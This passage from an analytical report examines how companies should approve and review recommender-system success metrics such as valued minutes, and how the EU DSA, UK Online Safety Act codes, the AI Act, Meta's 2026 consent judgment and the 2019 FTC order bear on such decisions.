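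An annual review of a metric seems a reasonable compromise between giving a team time to meet its goal and reconsidering the goal often enough. A team that gets a new metric every quarter will accomplish little, and Goodrow thinks YouTube would have missed its billion-hour goal if Wojcicki had added three others of equal priority. But that goal had a four-year term, and the main occasion for reconsidering it was the arrival of a new chief executive.

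The approval should set numerical conditions for withdrawing the metric, such as a one-percentage-point rise in next-day regret, confirmed by a repeat survey. Gilbert and colleagues' triggers only reopen the discussion, which makes a bad result easy to explain away. The company should also name a replacement metric, or teams will probably go back to minutes watched. Withdrawing the metric gets harder over time because creators and staff come to depend on it for income.

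### Re-scoring 40 past launches

The company can learn something about the valued-minutes metric by applying it to old decisions. Netflix and Meta researchers did this with new decision rules in the studies described earlier, but they compared the results with Netflix's north-star metric and a committee's past decisions. A company that cares about users' regret has to compare the results with that instead.

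Suppose the service reviews 40 changes that it launched because they raised minutes watched. It would have blocked six of them under the new metric, valued minutes. For four of the six, it still has a six-month holdout whose members answered a question about regretted time. In three cases, users who got the change reported more regret than the holdout, so blocking the change would have been right. In the fourth, they reported less regret.

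This shows that the new metric would change the decision in about one launch in seven. It also gives reviewers six changes to examine, including one where the metric was apparently wrong. But being right in three of four cases is very weak evidence that the metric is accurate. Coin flips would do at least as well 31% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the metric's true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. If the true rate were 75%, the company would need about 30 reversals with holdout data to distinguish it reliably from chance. At four such reversals per 40 launches, the company would have to re-score about 300 launches.

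If the two reversals without holdouts are included, the result could be anywhere from three to five out of six. Those two may also differ from the others, since companies are more likely to keep holdouts for large or disputed changes.

Checking whether the launches the metric would block turned out worse than the launches it would keep may be a better test than comparing the metric with a coin flip. Suppose holdout data also exist for 20 of the other 34 launches. The table shows two possible results.

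| | Launches with holdout data | Regret rose, possibility A | Regret rose, possibility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new metric would block | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The new metric would keep | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Under possibility A, regret rose in three out of four blocked launches (75%) and in 20% of the kept ones. A useless metric would produce a split at least this favourable only about 6% of the time, so this comparison makes the 75% fairly encouraging. Under possibility B, the figures are 75% and 70%, so the metric hardly distinguishes good launches from bad. The company has also learned that most of its launches increase regret.

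The agreement could also be misleading for other reasons. If the company built valued minutes from the same survey question that it asked the holdout, the metric and the holdout results would tend to agree even if the question were poor. If the team tried ten unrelated and useless versions of the metric on four cases each, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one scored three out of four or better. The team should therefore settle on the formula before testing it, or choose it using some of the launches and test it on the rest.

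All 40 changes had passed the old rule, so the exercise can test only whether valued minutes would block bad launches. To find out whether valued minutes would also allow good changes that were rejected because minutes fell, the company would have to retest those changes.

Old data also can't show how people would have responded to the new metric. Stray makes this point about an online shop that adds carbon emissions to its ranking. A test on past purchases will always show a loss of profit, because it leaves out customers who might buy more from such a shop and producers who might cut their emissions. Creators would have made different videos under valued minutes, some better and some designed to collect five-star ratings.

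Possibility A would be enough to justify a trial that uses valued minutes as one factor in launch decisions and keeps a holdout running, but not to justify linking the metric to pay.

### Who should sign

A product owner should propose the metric and answer for it, but shouldn't be the only person to approve it. The product owner knows the product best and can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame if the metric fails. But that person may also have the most to lose from admitting a mistake. Goodrow had staked his job on watch time. That commitment helped YouTube reach its target, but it would have made it awkward for him to argue that the target was wrong.

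A panel from several departments would notice more of a new metric's consequences. Mehrotra recalls that changes to YouTube quickly affected creators and advertisers, so decisions often needed engineers, lawyers and people who worked with creators. But panels are slower, and if eight people approve a metric together, none of them may feel responsible for it. Mehrotra's format limits this problem by inviting many people to comment on a written proposal while keeping the deciding group very small.

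A reviewer outside the growth team is the best person to judge the evidence, because they gain nothing if the metric is adopted. The reviewer could be a senior data scientist who reports to the head of research or finance and whose bonus doesn't depend on engagement. The reviewer should be able to refuse a metric whose link to the outcome is unproven. How much revenue to give up for less regret is a business decision, which the reviewer has no special authority to make.

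The chief executive has that authority. Only someone at Kamangar's level could have told employees that viewing hours mattered more than revenue. But chief executives have little time and rely on what subordinates choose to tell them, so they should receive the reviewer's opinion and any dissent unedited. They don't need to approve every weight.

Boards are even more remote. When Google's directors approved the $1.65 billion purchase of YouTube in 2006, they relied on spreadsheets Wojcicki had prepared, although her forecast of user growth hadn't fully convinced them. Boards usually depend on management's figures in this way. A board could still usefully approve any link between a metric and executives' pay, since executives shouldn't decide that themselves. This would add little protection at a company like Meta, whose chief executive controls the board.

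Each signature should probably have a separate meaning. The product owner would sign for the proposal and the independent reviewer for the evidence. The chief executive would sign for the trade-off if the metric applies to the whole company, but a head of product could do so if only one team uses it. The same rule could cover the AI agents that now rewrite reward functions at YouTube. An agent could search freely for better predictors of an approved outcome, but would need new signatures to change the outcome.

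### What users could decide

None of these signatories represents the people whose outcomes the metric is meant to measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* argues that democratic processes should govern how platforms construct metrics, because a number can make a political choice look objective. The paper suggests showing affected people pairs of posts that differ in one quality, such as how informative they are, and asking which should rank higher.

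Stray describes a small system in which participants had real influence. In the WeBuildAI project, researchers worked with a non-profit that delivers donated food. Donors, drivers, charities and other participants may disagree about how to weigh a driver's travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty, so the researchers helped stakeholders build models of their own preferences. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Stray describes participatory metric design on a large commercial platform as future work.

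*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which practitioners said they seldom had the freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. Giving users more settings isn't a substitute for consultation, since platform staff told Partnership on AI that only 1 or 2% of users ever adjust one. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer questions regularly. This would provide better data, but the company would still choose the questions.

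The company could go further by paying a jury of 24 randomly chosen users to spend two weekends hearing evidence and then advise on which outcome the metric should represent. The jurors would first need an accurate account of the present system, because *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites evidence that users' ideas of what recommenders aim for differ substantially from what those systems optimise.

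Jurors' lack of technical expertise is a stronger objection to juries than delay. Jurors can judge whether an hour of regretted viewing is worse than a missed recommendation, but most couldn't assess a causal estimate or choose a non-inferiority margin, and the company shouldn't ask them to. A jury that met once a year to discuss outcomes wouldn't delay ordinary launches, and YouTube's leaders took six months to agree on watch time without a jury.

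Random selection also doesn't guarantee that the jury includes the people most at risk. If 5% of users belong to a vulnerable group, a jury of 24 has a 29% chance of including none of them, so the company should reserve some seats. Users may also favour themselves over others. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, the feed that people rated highest left out more posts from the other political side. Creators and people who don't use the service also need a way to be heard, perhaps as witnesses.

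The best argument against giving a jury the final decision is that its members aren't accountable, because the jury disbands afterwards and nobody can dismiss them if users come to harm. An advisory jury avoids this problem, but the company can ignore its advice. The signatories should therefore have to publish the jury's recommendation with a written answer, and the same jurors could return at the review date to check whether the company had kept to that answer.

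## What do regulators and courts require?

Regulators and courts have begun to require parts of the process just described, but none of the main laws on online platforms makes a company get approval for a new success metric that way. The table compares five sets of rules by whether the company must look for conflicts between its metrics and users' outcomes, whether a named person or body must settle them, and whether an outsider can overrule the decision.

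| Rules | Must the company look? | Must someone named decide? | Can an outsider overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, on the largest platforms, at least once a year | Partly: top management approves risk policies | Yes: the European Commission, after a formal decision |
| UK Online Safety Act codes | Yes, for illegal content in some recommender tests | Partly: one person answers for compliance | Yes: the regulator Ofcom, if the company breaches a duty |
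| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not for ordinary feeds | Not for ordinary feeds | Not for ordinary feeds |
| Meta consent judgment, 2026 | Only for the protections for teenagers that it covers | No, not for ranking | Partly: an auditor approves corrective plans |
| US Federal Trade Commission order on Facebook, 2019 | Yes, for privacy | Yes, for privacy | Yes, for privacy |

### The Digital Services Act

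The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and lists testing and adapting the recommender system as one option.

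A very large platform therefore has to look for harm that its engagement metrics may not show, but it doesn't have to assess every launch. Between annual assessments, Article 34 requires a new one only before the company introduces a function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. A small change to a weight would rarely qualify, so ten such changes could together do serious damage without triggering an assessment, just as each could pass a non-inferiority margin.

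The duty to assess risks before launch has already led one platform to drop a feature. In April 2024 TikTok released its TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, and it threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok withdrew it, and that August the Commission made the withdrawal binding across the EU. This was a relatively easy case because TikTok could drop the programme without changing how it ranked videos.

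Article 41 requires each company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operational teams. A senior manager leads it, reports directly to the management body and can warn that body about risks. The management body must approve the company's risk policies and review them at least once a year. The company cannot remove the head of compliance without the management body's agreement.

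At Instagram, a head of compliance could have taken the proposal for a default break reminder directly to the board, bypassing any managers who feared having to explain a fall in the core metrics. But Article 41 gives the head of compliance no veto. The board that receives their warnings also protects their job, and that protection may be weak at a company whose chief executive controls the board.

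The DSA also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. A company that rejects an auditor's recommendation must explain why in writing and describe what it did instead. A launch team might give a similar written reason for overriding a guardrail, but the audit usually happens long after the launch.

### Where the European cases stand

By early December 2026 the Commission had published three sets of preliminary findings about addictive or harmful feed design. None is final. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover only if it later issues a non-compliance decision.

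| Date in 2026 | Service | Main changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, test the algorithm regularly |

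The first two sets of findings are about which evidence a company may ignore. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar point about Meta and night-time use. Both companies could have measured this usage from their own logs without a survey.

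These measures are still proxies for harm. Someone may open an app 30 times a day out of compulsion or because their friends are arranging a party. A 14-year-old using it at 3 a.m. is better evidence of harm, because the use probably replaces sleep. The Commission's approach would at least stop a company from counting every extra minute as a success without checking when it occurred.

The November findings cover the ranking in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more of them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that pressing "not interested" may not break the loop, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to explicit choices like this.

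For example, suppose a simple value model scores each video in a feed by its predicted minutes watched, minus 2 times the probability that the user will press "not interested".

| | Predicted minutes | Chance of "not interested" | Score, penalty of 2 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video, before the user presses the button | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Diet video, after several presses | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
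| Cooking video | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The model has learned from the user's several rejections of diet videos, but the diet video still ranks first when the penalty is 2. Raising the penalty to 3 would put the cooking video first. TikTok could therefore argue that it needs a different weight but can keep using viewing time.

Removing viewing time could also have side effects. The feed would probably rely more on likes, comments and shares. YouTube moved to watch time in 2012 because clicks had rewarded misleading videos. The Commission's list of possible changes mostly covers the inputs to the ranking. If the Commission also requires regular tests, it should say which user outcome they must measure. Otherwise, TikTok could stop using viewing time and still be unable to show that vulnerable users were better off.

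TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta also disputes the allegations against it and that the case on addictive design is still open.

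At its current pace, the Commission would struggle to settle conflicts over metrics as they arise. It opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach preliminary findings. A platform running 10,000 experiments a year would have finished more than 20,000 in that time.

In another part of the investigation, the Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026, The Brussels Times reports in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The commitments reduce the clicks needed to reach the tool for reporting illegal content from 11–20 to two, and let people explain their appeals against moderation decisions. Even these changes, which do not affect ranking, came 13 months after the preliminary findings.

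### The British codes

In the United Kingdom, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 partly through codes of practice. A company that follows a code counts as meeting the corresponding duty, and one that uses other methods has to record how those methods meet it. Under the codes, each service should name a person accountable to its most senior governance body for compliance with the safety duties. That person has to explain how the company protects users, but the codes don't require them to approve each ranking change.

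Ofcom's code on illegal content addresses routine experiments more directly than the DSA does. Under the code, services that test recommender changes on live users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content should collect and analyse safety metrics during those tests. The metrics help them judge, before launch, whether a change would expose users to more illegal content.

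The measure sets no non-inferiority margin, however, and illegal content is rare. Suppose 0.1% of users see some in a week, and a new ranking raises this to 0.11%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the rise takes about 1.6 million users in each arm. A test with 100,000 users per arm would miss it about nine times in ten. The company could truthfully report that it had collected safety metrics and found no significant change. If the code also set a margin or a minimum test size, companies would find it much harder to comply using a test that was unlikely to detect a change.

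Ofcom's separate code for protecting children also covers some legal content. Ofcom asks risky services to keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds. Some services must also let children give negative feedback on recommendations. Neither code requires companies to measure regret, lost sleep or general well-being in recommender tests, so a company can comply without looking for many of the conflicts described in earlier sections.

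Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to fix a breach and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can therefore overrule a company on harms that the Act covers, but it usually could not act against a feed just because people regret using it.

### Does the AI Act require a person to oversee the feed?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the output too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary social media or video feeds, so these requirements don't apply to their recommenders.

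In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, but the final law left them out. The Act's preamble instead refers to the Digital Services Act's risk rules for AI systems that are part of very large platforms. Some specialised recommenders could still count as high-risk, such as one that targets job advertisements or one intended to influence how people vote. A feed that affects voting only as a side effect probably wouldn't.

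The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban can apply to a recommender even if the Act doesn't classify it as high-risk. But proving a breach takes much more than showing that a feed maximises engagement, so the ban is unlikely to settle most disputes over metrics.

Extending Article 14 to feeds would solve only part of the problem. A stop button lets a person deal with a faulty output or a dangerous system, but someone overseeing a feed that works as designed also needs the authority to question its goal.

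### The Meta judgment of 26 August 2026

The most detailed U.S. requirements come from the settlement between Meta and the states, which ended the trial in Oakland. The settlement is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties agreed on. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it on 26 August and that it took effect the next day. Meta has six months from then to make the product changes, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

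The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no visible counts of likes or reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
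- an option to have a feed without personalised ranking.

Some of these terms reverse or go beyond Meta's earlier decisions about cosmetic filters and break reminders. Outsiders can therefore overrule a company on individual features, although for the filters it took more than six years.

None of the listed terms changes what Meta's ranking models learn to predict, the weights in the value model or the goals the company gives its teams. The commitment to "maintain, review, and improve" content protections for teenagers could affect which posts the feed leaves out, but it doesn't replace the metric the feed is optimised for. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, objects to this in its title. It points out that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and describes young people's attention as the inventory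 the company sells.

A time limit can reduce harm without changing a company's target for average use, but it may also lead the company to seek more time from lighter users. Suppose one teenager in ten uses Instagram for four hours a day and the other nine use it for 25 minutes. The average is 46.5 minutes, close to the 46-minute "milestone" that the Los Angeles trial made public. A two-hour limit lowers the average to 34.5 minutes. A team that still had to reach 46.5 would need to raise the nine lighter users from 25 minutes to about 38. Meta would still be complying fully, with all nine far below the limit.

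The optional feed has a different weakness. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who points out that few users change their default settings and that the option covers only the home feed. She also considers a chronological feed a poor alternative and would have preferred a feed built on topics and people that users choose. Her doubts about chronological feeds fit the results of the 2020 tests at Facebook and Instagram.

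### What the auditor can decide

The judgment also creates an independent auditor. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on who fills the role (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The auditor gets access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to the committee. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, describes the role as the central means of enforcement and notes that New Mexico didn't obtain an auditor in its own court order against Meta earlier that month.

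The auditor's most important power in disputes over metrics is to "establish and/or approve" the methods and metrics for judging compliance. Meta therefore can't just choose the number that makes a protection look successful. For "Take a Break", an auditor with this power could have insisted on the share of all teenagers who took a break, instead of the flattering figure for the few who had set the reminder.

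The choice of metric matters just as much for the night-time block. Meta might report that the block is on for 100% of accounts it classifies as teenagers', even if a fifth of teenagers have no block because its age checks mistook them for adults. The Center for Digital Democracy raises this problem and asks for outside scrutiny of the systems used to identify children. Even a perfect age check wouldn't show whether teenagers slept more or moved to another app.

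It is less clear how far the auditor can go in measuring such outcomes. The Wisconsin Department of Justice says that the auditor and the states would regularly assess the "implementation and efficacy" of the features. Bansal and Hendrix say that the auditor gets the access it needs to evaluate how Meta implements the terms. The auditor could study sleep or regret under the first description, but under the second it might only be able to check that Meta had built what it promised. The auditor's first set of metrics should show which reading applies.

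If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must prepare a corrective plan for the auditor's approval. The auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. An auditor who concluded that the ranking objective was undermining the protections could therefore recommend changing it, but could require a corrective plan only by treating the conflict as a material weakness in a term the judgment covers. Meta would probably contest that finding.

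Outsiders will also see little of the evidence, because the audit reports are confidential apart from public summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit founded by people who had worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification was important but that the public was unlikely to see the data. A summary might describe the time limits as effective without giving the figures a researcher would need to test the claim.

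One part of the settlement addresses the argument that users would move to less careful competitors. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on those rivals. This gives the states a reason to pursue those companies, and Meta doesn't have to accept the strictest limits alone.

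### The privacy committee of 2019

In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and privacy rules, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and ordered it to make specific people responsible for privacy. The company had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove one. Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only the privacy committee can dismiss them.

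Facebook also has to review the privacy risks of new or changed products before launch and document its decisions. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers have to certify every quarter that the company complies, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. An outside assessor checks the privacy programme.

These arrangements settle all three questions more firmly than the 2026 judgment does, but only for privacy. The committee had existed for about two years when Instagram rejected the default break reminder in 2022. The reminder concerned how long children used the app, so the committee had no particular reason under the order to see the proposal.

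A similar order could cover conflicts over metrics if it required executives to certify something they could check. For example, an executive could certify that the company had recorded a written reason for every launch that breached a guardrail, and an assessor could then compare the launch log with the test results. No chief executive could honestly certify that users were no worse off, because surveys are too noisy and the measures often conflict.

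The 2019 order has had mixed results. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully, and cited gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta rejected the allegations. The outside assessor seems to have given the FTC useful evidence, but the committee and the certifications had not prevented the gaps. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the order, partly because it left Meta's financial incentives unchanged. Critics of the 2026 settlement make the same complaint.

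### Georgetown's disclosure proposal

In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that platforms disclose the data and weights their recommenders use, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge product teams. Long-term value here means roughly what people want for themselves when they stop to think about it. The institute also wants platforms to run long holdouts and have independent auditors check the results.

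Disclosing weights alone would be of limited help, because a term's effect on the ranking also depends on how much its prediction varies between posts. Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, the values X published. Suppose also that the predicted chance of a like typically varies by 5 percentage points between posts, and the chance of a report by 0.002 points. Likes then move the score by about 0.025 and reports by about 0.005, a fifth as much, even though the weight on reports is 468 times as large in magnitude. A useful disclosure would include how much each term changes the ranking, and it would need regular updates because companies change their weights often.

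Team metrics may be the most valuable part of the proposal. According to trial testimony, an expected loss in core metrics stopped Instagram's break reminder, and a list of ranking weights would not have shown that. But a company could avoid a narrow rule by calling its targets something else. Zuckerberg testified that the "milestones" for time spent were not goals. A disclosure rule should therefore cover any figure that affects pay, or that a manager has to explain to superiors when it falls, whatever the company calls it.

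Disclosure would let researchers, journalists and regulators see that a team responsible for teenagers' well-being was also responsible for how much time teenagers spent on the platform, and ask who decides when those goals conflict. It wouldn't give anyone the power to overrule a company.

### Free speech and trade secrets

American companies can argue that the order of a feed is their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that ranks only by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than one that adds editorial judgments about quality.

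The argument has already limited California's power to require one of the changes that Meta has now accepted. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce most of its law on addictive feeds for minors, but blocked the part on displaying like counts. Holt (2026), in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, notes that Google, Meta and TikTok are suing the state over its law on addictive features. Meta can nevertheless agree to hide like counts in a settlement. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it isn't clear whether anyone else, including users whose access the settlement terms restrict, has any legal way to challenge those terms.

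This makes settlements quick, but the people affected had no part in the agreement. Ruane also worries that age checks will require Meta to collect more data on everyone, and that restrictions on sexual content could reach material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. Requiring a company to measure and record the effects of its ranking, without dictating which posts should rank higher, raises fewer of these concerns but still raises some. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to express opinions on contested subjects.

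Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing a complete formula than to publishing goals and results. Rivals could copy a ranking system, and spammers could exploit its exact weights. X published its weights in 2026, so at least one company thought the risk acceptable, but it held back the systems that detect rule-breaking. The DSA lets companies remove confidential information from public reports while regulators still see the full version. The same compromise could work for metrics, because a company can disclose that a team has to raise average use by six minutes, or how many people in a holdout regretted their time, without publishing its source code.

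### Compliance on paper

Legal duties can also lead companies to produce documents without changing many decisions. Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International makes this criticism of the DSA in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026). She argues that because enforcement relies on the platforms' own risk reports, regulators have to prove that a company fell short of standards that nobody has set clearly. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

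Shifting the burden of proof to the company would help when it holds nearly all the data. It would help less if a regulator demanded proof that a feed was harmless, since no test can establish that. A regulator could instead require evidence that a specified outcome, such as late-night use by 13- to 15-year-olds, had not worsened by more than a stated margin. Companies already use this standard for their own guardrails.

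Clearer standards would also answer some of the legal doubts. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Commission's findings against Meta contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll, and Article 35 gives companies some choice over how to reduce a risk. However, Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that a senior EU official admitted the November case targeted TikTok's engagement-based business model. If the Commission wants to change what a platform optimises, a final decision that named the outcome and the evidence required would be easier to defend in court and to follow than an instruction to be "less engagement-oriented".

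Regulators could check whether a company complies only on paper by asking for a list of launches in which a safety metric got worse, with what was decided in each case and who decided it. If a company had 300 such launches in a year and never stopped, changed or delayed one, its risk assessment probably wasn't influencing decisions. A few blocked launches wouldn't prove that it was, since a company can block unimportant changes to appear compliant. An auditor should therefore start with the launches that raised engagement most.
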